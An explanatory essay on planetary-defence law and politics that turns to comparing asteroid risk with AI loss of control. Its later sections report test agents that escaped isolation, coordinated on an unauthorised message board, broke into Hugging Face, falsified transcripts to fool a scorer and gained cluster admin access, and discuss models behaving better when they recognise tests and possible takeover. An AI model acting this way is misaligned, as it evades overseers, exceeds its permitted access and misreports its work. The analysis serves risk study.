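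Before the mission, Brazil was in no danger. Brazilians would prefer a push that moved the impact point west, over the Pacific, but a kinetic impactor may be able to push in only one direction. In *The Worst Case*, Marks (2022) imagines the United States moving an asteroid's impact point along a line that passes through Moscow, and Russia threatening retaliation or striking first. According to *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin), SMPAG's lawyers called moving the risk from one region to another "extremely problematic".

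An old ethical argument for leaving the asteroid alone is that deaths in Quito would then be a natural disaster, while deaths in Belém after a failed mission would result from someone's choice. But a government that could have saved Quito and declined would struggle to explain that decision, and it can partly control the chance of failure. If the mission needs four working impactors, each works 90% of the time, and failures are independent, launching four gives a 66% chance of success and launching six gives 98%. Launching spares would make Brazil much more likely to consent.

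### Liability for a diverted asteroid

The Liability Convention of 1972 covers damage by "space objects", meaning things that people have launched. The launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, but for damage in space, such as a wrecked satellite, it pays only if it was at fault. States that arranged for the launch or provided the territory or launch site also count as launching states, and a victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.

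A spacecraft caused the asteroid to hit Belém, but the asteroid is not itself a space object. SMPAG's legal group thought the spacecraft's role would ordinarily be enough to make the launching state liable, though this would be less clear if something else had also affected the asteroid's path. Kendal and colleagues think it is unclear whether the convention applies. Johnson accepts that the text points to full liability but finds it hard to imagine anyone applying it so rigidly, because its drafters had falling rockets in mind.

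Even the possibility of liability gives governments a reason not to attempt a deflection. A government might owe compensation if a partial deflection moved the impact from Quito to Belém, but it would owe nothing if it did nothing and Quito was destroyed. Johnson proposes freeing states from liability unless they acted negligently or maliciously. That would remove the deterrent but leave the people of Belém with no claim, so Brazil would have even more reason to object to the launch.

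Kendal and colleagues suggest sharing the liability. If SMPAG's members agreed on a detailed plan, one could argue that all of them had arranged the launch and were jointly liable, though Kendal and colleagues concede that current legal practice would probably not support this. The proposal might also discourage members from agreeing to a plan, since they could avoid liability by refusing. It is also unclear whether a threatened country that merely asks for a mission has "procured" the launch. If it has, Ecuador might share the liability to Brazil. The legal group advised discussing compensation before a mission rather than after an accident.

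### Keyholes

A deflection that prevents one impact can also put Earth at risk of a later one. When an asteroid passes close to Earth, Earth's gravity bends its path and changes how long it takes to orbit the Sun. For a few values of the new orbital period, the asteroid and Earth arrive at the same place again some years later. This happens only if the asteroid passes through a small region of space near Earth, which astronomers call a keyhole.

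Apophis is the best-known case. Its close pass in April 2029 will lengthen its orbital period from a little under 11 months to about 14. If the new period had one particular value, Apophis would complete six orbits while Earth completed seven, and would hit Earth in April 2036. Astronomers ruled out this impact in 2013. The 2036 keyhole was less than a kilometre wide, while Earth is 12,742 km wide, so the flyby magnifies small differences in the asteroid's position more than ten-thousandfold.

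A weak push before such a flyby can therefore matter a great deal. One DART-sized impact would change the speed of an asteroid as large as Apophis by only about 0.18 mm per second, but a year later the asteroid would be some 17 km from where it would otherwise have been, many times the width of that keyhole. A spacecraft could use this effect to steer an asteroid away from a keyhole, since moving it a few kilometres is far easier than moving it an Earth radius, but it could also push a harmless asteroid into a keyhole nearby. Deflected asteroids are especially at risk of entering a keyhole, because planners are unlikely to push harder than necessary and the asteroid may still pass close to Earth.

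One answer, published in Scientific American, is to follow the main push with a small correction. A gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers beside the asteroid and tugs it with its own weak gravity, could steer the asteroid clear of any keyhole. In a year, a one-tonne spacecraft 100 metres from the asteroid's centre would change the asteroid's speed by about 0.2 mm per second, which is too little for most deflections but enough for this correction. Nobody has flown a gravity tractor, and according to the article, nuclear explosions cannot be controlled so finely.

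### When only a nuclear explosion would work

By the same rule of thumb, deflecting a 2 km asteroid with ten years to spare would take about 6,000 DART-sized impacts, far too many to be practical. Kendal and colleagues report wide agreement that nuclear explosives are the only option available today for asteroids that are larger than 2 km or discovered at short notice.

The usual plan is to set off the device above the asteroid's surface. X-rays from the explosion vaporise a layer of rock, and the recoil from the escaping vapour pushes the asteroid. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that a single explosion that changed the asteroid's velocity by more than about one metre per second would break it up. They recommended a series of explosions, each of 20 megatons or less, with measurements in between.

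Kendal and colleagues consider metal penetrators an alternative. These would smash an asteroid into pieces small enough to burn up or burst harmlessly in the atmosphere. They think such methods could handle asteroids up to about a kilometre across, depending on density, speed and warning time. Philip Lubin, one of the three, developed the idea, which nobody has tried on an asteroid.

The hardest case is a comet about 10 km across. Marks points out that telescopes might not see one until it was as close to the Sun as Jupiter, and that it could reach Earth within a year, much less time than a mission takes to build. He concludes that governments should keep nuclear devices ready to launch or already in space. (Even this has a limit. Above about 40 km, according to a calculation that Marks cites, the world's whole nuclear arsenal could not blow the object apart.)

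His argument depends on weighing the consequences of an impact as well as its probability. If one such impact every 100 million years killed all eight billion people, the average would be 80 deaths a year. But keeping nuclear devices ready could also make nuclear war more likely. If such a war killed a billion people, keeping the devices ready would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of war by more than about 1 in 12 million a year. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. Marks could reply that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, which would strengthen the case for readiness, but a nuclear war might also bring down civilisation.

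### Whether a nuclear deflection would be legal

| Treaty | Rule | Effect on a nuclear deflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Bans the explosion itself |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit around Earth, on celestial bodies or stationed in space in any other way | Bans keeping a device ready in space |
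| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | States without nuclear weapons may not acquire nuclear explosives, and nuclear powers may not hand them over | Leaves the device, and control of it, with a nuclear power |

SMPAG's legal group concluded that a nuclear device remains a weapon under the Outer Space Treaty even if its owner means to use it only on asteroids, because the same device could destroy a city. On that reading, the treaty prohibits the pre-positioned devices that Marks proposes. A rocket that flew straight from the ground to an asteroid might not breach the treaty, since it arguably would neither place the device in orbit nor station it in space. But spacecraft bound for other bodies often orbit Earth first.

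The test ban is the greater obstacle because it covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. Kendal and colleagues argue for a narrower reading. The treaty followed a 1.4-megaton US explosion 400 km up in 1962, which damaged satellites, and it was meant to keep radioactivity out of the human environment. They infer that it might not apply to an explosion in deep space, far from anything people use. Their reading fits the treaty's purpose but not its wording, which SMPAG's lawyers are probably right to read as a complete ban. Kendal and colleagues also imagine a device that could explode only near an asteroid and so could never be a weapon. That might satisfy the Outer Space Treaty, but exploding it would still break the test ban.

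France and China never joined the test-ban treaty, and any member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A dangerous asteroid would surely qualify. Withdrawal would make the explosion lawful under that treaty, but it would also weaken a ban that has lasted for more than 60 years.

The legal group also considered when a state may break its obligations without doing wrong:

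- Distress covers an act that is the only reasonable way to save lives, unless it endangers more lives than it saves.
- Necessity covers an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The threat must be clearly established, and the act must not seriously harm the essential interests of other states.
- Consent prevents a state that asked for the mission, took part in it or perhaps only supported it from complaining afterwards. States that stayed silent could still complain.

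The legal excuse of necessity would work well for deflecting a comet that threatened everyone. It would be weakest in the cases most likely to cause a dispute, such as the asteroid heading for Quito, where a push that puts Brazil in danger may well harm Brazil's essential interests.

The UN Security Council could give a deflection mission the strongest legal backing. It can authorise or order action against a "threat to the peace", and its decisions override other treaties, including the test ban. The Council called the Ebola epidemic of 2014 a threat to international peace and security, so it would probably not matter that an asteroid is a natural hazard. But each of the five permanent members can veto a decision, and one of them might lie on the path the impact point would follow as the asteroid was deflected. If a member used its veto, the General Assembly could recommend a mission, which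 would add political support but could not override the test ban.

There is no procedure for bringing an asteroid threat to the Council. A state using an ordinary kinetic impactor would not need to go there anyway, since no treaty bans the method. Haddaji, Harris and colleagues wrote about nuclear devices again after the 2020 report and still described the legal issues as numerous and unprecedented.

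### The power to deflect and the power to direct

In 1994, the astronomer Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that deflection technology could be more dangerous than asteroids, because any method that can push a large asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

They put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilisation at about 1 in 5,000 per century. A survey would probably give decades of warning, so waiting to build a deflection system would add very little risk. Building one early would give people the means to cause such an impact, and they thought the yearly chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than that of a natural impact. They noted that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive, and argued that fear of retaliation would not deter every ruler. They advised surveying the sky at once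 and building nothing until astronomers found a threatening object.

Sagan and Ostro estimated how often an attacker would find a suitable asteroid. Roughly 100 large asteroids were then known to cross Earth's orbit, and about one a century would pass close enough to redirect. Their best candidate, 1991 OA, would need explosions totalling about 60 megatons to make it hit Earth in 2070. They expected that there were some 2,000 such asteroids, which would provide an opportunity about every five years once astronomers had catalogued them all. At the same rate per asteroid, the large asteroids that NASA now lists would provide one about every 11 years.

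The most detailed reply is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, from Founders Pledge, a research group that advises donors. It argues, among other things, that aiming an asteroid at Earth is much harder than deflecting one, because a defender only has to make it miss. An asteroid on course for the centre of Earth must move one Earth radius to miss, while one that would pass at the distance of the Moon must move about 60 Earth radii to hit. With ten years to act, moving it that far takes a speed change of about 40 cm per second, which for a 1 km asteroid would require about 45,000 DART-sized impacts. Present kinetic impactors could not do this, so the worry concerns nuclear explosives. Sagan and Ostro themselves thought other methods were either too weak or too far off.

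The reply also calls an asteroid a poor weapon. It would take months or years to arrive, by which time the dispute might be over, and telescopes would probably detect its change of course. It could be used only once and might ruin the attacker's own country. Founders Pledge quotes analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, who thought that using even a small asteroid would take months at best between decision and strike. A state that could redirect an asteroid would already have nuclear weapons, and a terrorist group could find a cheaper weapon.

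Sagan and Ostro had already asked in 1994 whether all countries would share their data, and whether anyone would be watching for nuclear explosions 300 million km away, perhaps hidden behind the asteroid. Surveys have improved since then, so a secret diversion now looks harder. The argument that an attack would be irrational is weaker, because Sagan and Ostro were worried about irrational rulers. Founders Pledge acknowledges that near-omnicidal groups have existed, but argues that other weapons would suit them better.

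Founders Pledge also argues that the target country could push the asteroid away again. But it could do so only if it had already built a deflection system, which counts against Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait. Marks also argues against waiting, because any future technology strong enough to stop a 10 km comet would be open to misuse too. Waiting would therefore not remove the danger, and it would leave Earth defenceless in the meantime. Sagan and Ostro thought civilisation could not afford a defence against such comets, and that its risks would be even less acceptable.

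Their advice has held up well for the large asteroids they mainly discussed. Surveys have found nearly all of these without turning up a threat, and nobody has needed the nuclear system they feared. Their argument is much weaker against kinetic impactors for asteroids of 50 to 150 metres, because asteroids that small could not be used to cause a global disaster. The impactors are more likely to be misused against satellites, since Kendal and colleagues note that the rockets and payloads resemble anti-satellite weapons. The owner's rivals would probably see such a system as a weapon, while friendly countries would see it as a defence against asteroids.

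### Proposals for reform

Kendal and colleagues propose a new treaty-like agreement in which some duties and bans would be enforceable and the rest would be open to negotiation case by case. It would include companies as well as governments, represent countries that cannot launch anything, and give regions in an asteroid's path the right to request and receive help. They would not amend the Outer Space Treaty because they fear that reopening it would invite unrelated political changes.

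Their first principle is to preserve all human life "without discrimination". This is uncontroversial, but it does not settle whether to risk Belém to protect Quito, and negotiating case by case would leave the hardest decision until the crisis. A right to receive help also means little unless a particular state has a duty to provide it.

Johnson would rather fix the individual gaps. He wants a clear duty to warn, a clearer duty to protect, relief from liability and an advance ruling on nuclear devices. He suggests that the General Assembly could adopt the duty to warn. That would be quick, but its resolutions do not bind states in the way he seems to want. If governments agreed on a nuclear exception in advance, they would not have to argue about it under a deadline. But the exception might also give states a respectable excuse for a weapons programme, and Kendal and colleagues insist that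 planetary defence rules must not undermine the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

A standing body with the power to decide would solve the problem most directly. In *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, the political theorist Dufek argues that it would have to be something close to a world government. He accuses the advocates of planetary defence of "excessive simplification as well as naivety" about politics. He argues that decisions about nuclear weapons and lasers that put whole countries at risk need common laws and someone able to enforce them, and that a loose network of agencies has neither. He does not recommend a world state and doubts that it could be democratic, but he thinks people who want a global defence should admit what it requires.

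The charge of naivety is partly fair, since SMPAG's last exercise assumed that governments would agree. But Dufek's conclusion goes too far if the aim is only to deflect one asteroid. A single country with a few rockets could do that without anyone's permission, so his argument applies to a permanent system with weapons on standby, which hardly anyone is proposing for the smaller asteroids. It would also be strange to create a world state to remove so small an average risk. A world state would have the flaw Sagan and Ostro saw in deflection itself, since the power to protect everyone could also be used to harm them.

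Another possibility is a security community, which in political science means a group of countries that trust one another enough to have stopped preparing for war among themselves. Its members could share a deflection system without fearing it. The book that contains Dufek's chapter proposes a related "semi-cosmopolitan" order, with stronger global powers but no world government. Dufek objects that this order would need a sense of common identity, which he calls a fragile utopian goal at a time of resurgent nationalism. Sagan and Ostro were more hopeful and thought that a common enemy might bring nations together. But such trust takes decades to build and cannot be arranged once an asteroid is on its way. It would also help least with countries outside the group, so a community that included Ecuador but not Brazil would not help the planners in Quito.

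The last option is to keep the present arrangement, in which experts advise and willing governments act. It worked for warnings in 2025, it costs little, and no single country can block a mission, but critics fear that no country will start one. Kendal and colleagues note that SMPAG's own work plan raises the problem that no nation seems willing to take responsibility. Johnson expects civilian and military agencies to fight over who is in charge, even within one government. According to Space Daily, Kendal doubts that SMPAG would play the central role many people assume, and she thinks non-binding agreements are no longer enough.

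A few advance agreements would improve the informal arrangement without a treaty or a new institution. Governments able to launch a mission could settle how to compensate countries along the line, and promise to consult them before choosing a direction. The permanent members of the Security Council could agree on criteria for a one-time nuclear exception, an idea that Kendal and colleagues mention in passing. None of this would stop a government determined to act alone, but it would give one that wanted to cooperate agreed terms to work from. It is doubtful that the permanent members would sign even that much, because each would be giving up some freedom in return for protection against an event that will probably not happen in its leaders' lifetimes.

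## How far AI loss of control resembles an asteroid

SMPAG's members can plan together partly because no government wants an asteroid to hit Earth. Some of the people most worried about AI hope governments will come to see loss of control the same way, and several have directly compared it to an asteroid.

### Who makes the comparison

The best-known comparison of AI to an asteroid is Max Tegmark's April 2023 essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks readers to imagine that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He expects that humanity would rush to deflect it. He then cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. His asteroid stands for superintelligence,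 meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The title refers to a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid, but it fails because of lobbying, celebrity gossip and "asteroid denial". Tegmark rewrites the common objections to AI warnings as things a denier in the film might say. The claim that human-level AI is impossible becomes "There is no asteroid", and the claim that AI is too useful to stop becomes "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". Later in the year the essay appeared, TIME asked him which book or film best represented the most likely AI future, and he named this film.

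An admirer of Max Tegmark's essay wrote in *Max Tegmark's new Time article* that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who doubts these warnings, would find it much harder to offer a rival analogy this time. LeCun could more easily reply that the essay assumes the point in dispute. The film's astronomers can see the asteroid, so denying it is foolish, but the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether companies can build a superintelligence that escapes control. Tegmark argues separately that they can, so his case does not rest on the film alone.

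The comparison came back in the autumn of 2026, after several AI researchers had said publicly that they feared what they were building. *L'intelligenza artificiale fa paura (a volte) anche a chi la costruisce*, an article in the Italian newspaper Domani, described AI as more like an asteroid than like climate change or nuclear war, because its probability is hard to estimate. This reasoning is mistaken, because the risk of an asteroid impact is the best calculated of the three.

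### Why rivals might share an interest

The comparison with an asteroid is strongest if the pessimists are right about the outcome. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. If the prediction is right, the country that built superintelligence would lose along with everyone else, so neither the United States nor China could gain by building it first. Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race. Both governments could see that they had a reason to prevent extinction, even if they did not trust each other.

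In one respect, rival governments should find it easier to coordinate on AI loss of control than on asteroid defence. A small asteroid threatens particular places, but an AI system that could end civilisation would threaten every country, so governments would not have to argue over who bears the risk.

A shared interest may not keep governments together for long. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that a clear danger, such as an asteroid on a collision course, would unite people. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he says the Covid pandemic made him think such unity is temporary. People pulled together at first, then divided along the usual national and political lines. He now expects a few months of cooperation at most. A deflection mission would need years of cooperation, and any agreement on AI probably would too.

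How much of the argument holds depends on how AI compares with an asteroid in five respects: where the danger comes from, whether it reacts to being watched, how well anyone can know the odds, who gains from it, and whether there is a remedy.

### Where the danger comes from

Unlike asteroids, AI systems result from human decisions. Developers build them, choose what to train them for, and decide which computers the systems can reach. An intrusion in July 2026 provides the best evidence so far on whether governments could treat an AI system as an external threat.

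OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task by themselves, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and includes it among dangerous actions "that no human directed".

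Cotra (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

To Hugging Face, the intrusion somewhat resembled an asteroid, because it came from outside and nobody had aimed it. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face could see the damage, but the clearest evidence of the cause was in OpenAI's records.

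An agent left the first message on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Their fix happened to wipe the message board, but they restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The security alert that led to the discovery of the agents came 68 days after the first message.

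The main causes were also under OpenAI's control. Its training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the agents more inclined to do it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The trouble therefore came largely from agents that kept trying when they should have been able to give up. OpenAI had also tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the public safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

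An AI system may therefore be an outside threat to its victims, including other countries, but it is not one to its developer or to the government that regulates the developer. This large difference from an asteroid is mostly hopeful, because somebody could have prevented the incident at several points.

The difference could shrink. Cotra thinks that by about early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside the company that made them. More capable models might later join it, protect it and eventually take control of the company's work. In her judgment, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, the July incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, though she says the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. If she is right, the developer could no longer fix the problem, and the system would be more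 like a threat from outside. But it would resemble a hostile army more than an asteroid, because it could respond to attempts to stop it.

### Whether it reacts to being observed

Observing an asteroid does not change its path, but AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and that they acted covertly less often when they were aware of this. A model can therefore pass a safety test because it recognises the test.

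Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that such a model always fails a test it does not recognise. If it never recognises tests, a single pass rules misbehaviour out. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the chance after a pass is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9} \approx 9.1\%$$

so the test has revealed almost nothing. Ten passes would bring the chance down to about 3.7%, provided the model's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. If it recognises every test of that kind, further passes add nothing. Astronomers do not have this problem. Each good measurement of an asteroid narrows the range of places it could be.

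The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew they were in a test, and it made their behaviour worse. OpenAI found that most of them already had the correct answers by cheating, although early reports said they were looking for the answers. These agents had concluded from public documents that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, and many kept attacking for days to get round that check. OpenAI's own version of the program did not include it, so these attacks did not improve their scores.

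The agents also interfered with the evidence, which an asteroid cannot do. In about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined, the record of what an agent had done was false. These were small attempts that were fairly easy to spot, and the agents meant them to fool the scoring program, not human readers. But people read the same transcripts, and Cotra could not rule out more extensive tampering that was harder to detect.

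Observers of AI have some advantages that astronomers lack. A developer can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions and can often read the reasoning it writes as it works, which is how OpenAI reconstructed much of the incident. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation with hindsight, so it is uncertain how well that monitoring would detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The comparison clearly fails because a model, unlike an asteroid, can react to being observed. This problem gets worse as models improve, because a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests.

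### How well anyone can know the odds

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He gave about one in a million for asteroids and comets and about one in ten for AI that does not share human aims, which is 100,000 times higher. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that AI accounts for about ten percentage points of his total risk estimate of roughly 17%.

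The two figures rest on very different evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain that the asteroid figure is credible because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Both estimates are possible because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

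Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue that nothing similar is possible for AI. There are no past cases of a superintelligence escaping control to count, and no theory from which to calculate the chance. That leaves personal judgment, and judgments vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, whereas the three centres' first figures for 2024 YR4 differed by no more than 20%. This is also the weak point in Tegmark's imagined poll, since astronomers can calculate the answer and check one another's work, so nobody needs to ask for their opinions.

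A good record on ordinary forecasts is little evidence of skill with very rare events, so it does not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of everything they predict, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which of the two was better. That figure assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck in how the questions turned out would mostly cancel out, and the same method gives about 100,000 forecasts. That is still far too many to be practical, so the argument holds.

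They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. *AI could possibly end humanity*, a September 2026 New York Times article by Broad and Metz, quotes similar complaints. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company and saw these worries develop at Oxford, says too many thinkers interpret every event in light of a story they have told for more than a decade.

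| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet | 100 years | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | about 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | 3% (median) |
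| Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI destroys humanity | 10 years | above 10% |

More recent estimates are no closer together. Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of AI, gave the 10% figure as what he would tell governments, but he has also said he thinks the existential threat is above 50%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from late 2026, gives his estimate as 10 to 20%. Hubinger leads research at the AI developer Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His figure comes second-hand, from a Kannada-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). Ord's later talk describes how the risk has changed but does not settle whether it has gone up or down. He found some comfort in the shift to language models, which are not agents by nature, although he expected people to make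 agents out of them. People have since done so, as with the Hugging Face agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. They think anyone who wants to limit people's freedom must justify the estimate behind the limit, and that governments should choose policies that would help across the whole range of estimates, including if the risk is negligible. They also say restrictions would probably increase the risk.

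One reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it either, and that a policy chosen to suit a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the numbers more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful and can inform policy. The reader's argument is stronger and hard to answer, because a government that decides to do nothing is also acting on an estimate, usually without stating it.

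It is also hard to say what an estimate of AI risk measures. Malcolm Sharpe, another reader of the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that scientists can calculate the asteroid risk as if nobody would try to deflect an asteroid, then ask how much a defence would reduce it. With AI, leaving out human action removes the risk altogether. It is also unrealistic to assume that developers would carry on but make no effort at safety, because customers want AI that does what they ask. An estimate of 10% could therefore mean 10% with today's precautions, or with whatever precautions the forecaster expects, and these call for different responses.

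Evidence could in principle bring the estimates together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this happens for asteroids, where enough data will override a forecaster's initial guess, but that AI estimates remain tied to the forecaster's starting assumptions. The 2022 tournament fits that description, since few participants changed their minds even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. The July incident gave people something concrete to argue about, but it is evidence about how agents behave, and estimating the chance of extinction from it is still a matter of judgment.

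Evidence about AI loss of control is also less open than astronomers' public data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluator METR, was the work of three researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But OpenAI had requested the study and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents kept going for another six days and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The public has mainly the company's account of that period.

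The comparison therefore fails for now on knowledge of the risk, but that does not mean AI deserves less attention than asteroids. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 3,800 times Ord's figure for asteroids, and according to Broad and Metz, NASA puts the chance this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that uncertainty of several orders of magnitude may be appropriate even after a lot of research. If Ord's AI figure were 100 times too high, the corrected figure would still be 1,000 times his asteroid figure. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the true figure could be lower still, and the evidence does not rule that out. But governments that spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on asteroids would find it hard to justify spending nothing on a danger that may be far more likely.

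### Who gains from it

Deflecting an asteroid costs a government only the price of the mission, because nobody makes money from the asteroid itself. AI already brings in a lot of money, and its supporters expect it to produce medicines and scientific discoveries. Tegmark accepts that superintelligence could have a huge upside if its goals match ours. His joke about the "valuable" asteroid works because a real asteroid heading for Earth has no such upside.

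The difference affects how likely a catastrophe must be before a government wants to prevent the technology. Suppose AI brings a gain $G$ if all goes well and a loss $L$ if people lose control, and the probability of losing control is $p$. A government that looks only at averages would rather do without it when

$$pL > (1-p)\,G$$

An asteroid brings no gain, so $G$ is zero and any real chance of impact is enough to make a government want to avoid it. For AI, the better choice depends on $p$. At Ord's 10%, stopping is better if the loss is more than nine times the gain. At the AI experts' 3%, the loss must be more than 32 times the gain, and at the superforecasters' 0.38%, more than about 260 times. Two governments with the same values could therefore want opposite things because they believe different forecasters.

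One way out is to treat extinction as a loss so large that no gain could outweigh it. Governments would then oppose AI at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this reasoning would make every conceivable threat of extinction an overriding priority, however unlikely. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything one gives up by believing. Their objection is fair, so the shared interest depends on governments agreeing that the chance of extinction is substantial, as well as on the size of the loss.

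AI's benefits also give opponents of restrictions an argument that nobody could make about an asteroid. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, and that holding it back could leave people without tools against other threats, such as a devastating asteroid strike. The asteroid example is weak, because NASA has already moved an asteroid without advanced AI and the chance of a strike is very low. The article's vaccine example is better, because another pandemic is quite likely and a faster vaccine could save many lives.

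An AI developer also keeps much of the profit if things go well, while people in every country share the harm if they do not. So the people with the most to say about the danger may also gain the most from taking the risk. Alexander Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned in late 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving systems. Common Dreams reports that he urged the industry to act differently but said he believed a good outcome was possible.

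Rival governments probably share an interest in avoiding loss of control of AI, but they also have reasons to want the technology that could cause it, and competition between developers strengthens those reasons. For anyone who hopes that governments will cooperate over AI as they do over asteroids, this is the most serious difference between the two risks.

### Whether there is a remedy

Engineers can calculate the push needed to deflect an asteroid and, since DART, check the calculation against a real test. There is no equivalent for AI. Nobody can say how much extra monitoring would halve the chance of losing control of a particular model. In 2023 Tegmark wrote that researchers had failed to develop a trustworthy plan for making superintelligence safe, and nothing OpenAI has published about the July incident amounts to one. The company quarantined the main model responsible, delayed some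 of its training, and said it would isolate its tests better, restrict internet access and spend more on monitoring models' reasoning. These are sensible repairs to known faults, and the finding that its public safeguards would have caught the agents suggests they would help. But that check used an incident the company already understood, and a more capable model might look for weaknesses the safeguards do not cover.

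A full-scale test would also be much harder to arrange for AI. DART's engineers chose an asteroid that could not hit Earth, so if the test had failed, they would have lost only a spacecraft. AI developers can practise on weaker models, but a safeguard that contains a weak model may not contain a strong one, and testing it on a model strong enough to escape would create the danger it was meant to study.

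Despite DART, none of the deflection methods devised so far would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. There is therefore no tested way to prevent a catastrophe of that size from either an asteroid or AI loss of control. This matters much less for asteroids, because surveys have found nearly all asteroids larger than a kilometre, and none of those found is on course to hit Earth.

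People can stop building an AI system or switch it off, which they cannot do with an asteroid. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently forceful government response could still avert a catastrophe. Broad and Metz note that companies can shut down today's systems when they misbehave, although some experts worry that later ones will resist. In July, OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its security alert went off, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face. Shutdown works only if the developer notices the problem before losing control and is willing to stop.

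## Who pays and who can undo the effort: incentives in asteroid defence and AI development

An AI developer's willingness to stop depends partly on what its rivals will do. Asteroid defence hardly has this problem, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, whatever other countries do. Economists describe this difference in terms of how separate efforts combine into a shared benefit.

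### The best effort and the weakest effort

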